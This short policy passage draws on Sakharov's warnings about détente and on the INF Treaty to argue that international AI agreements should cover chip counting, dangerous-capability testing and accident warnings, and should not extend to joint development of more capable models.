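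Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a prominent dissident, supported arms control. But he warned Western governments against a détente that ignored the lack of freedom in the Soviet Union. He argued that people who cannot criticise their rulers cannot stop them from cheating or preparing for war. The Soviet biological weapons programme proved him right, because citizens who knew about it could not tell a newspaper. A treaty with a closed government therefore needs stronger inspections than one with an open government.

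The INF Treaty limited American and Soviet missiles without giving either government anything to use against its own people. AI agreements can follow that example if they provide for counting chips, testing models for dangerous skills and warning of accidents. Jointly building a more capable AI would not follow it, because the Chinese police could use a better model against the public in many ways.
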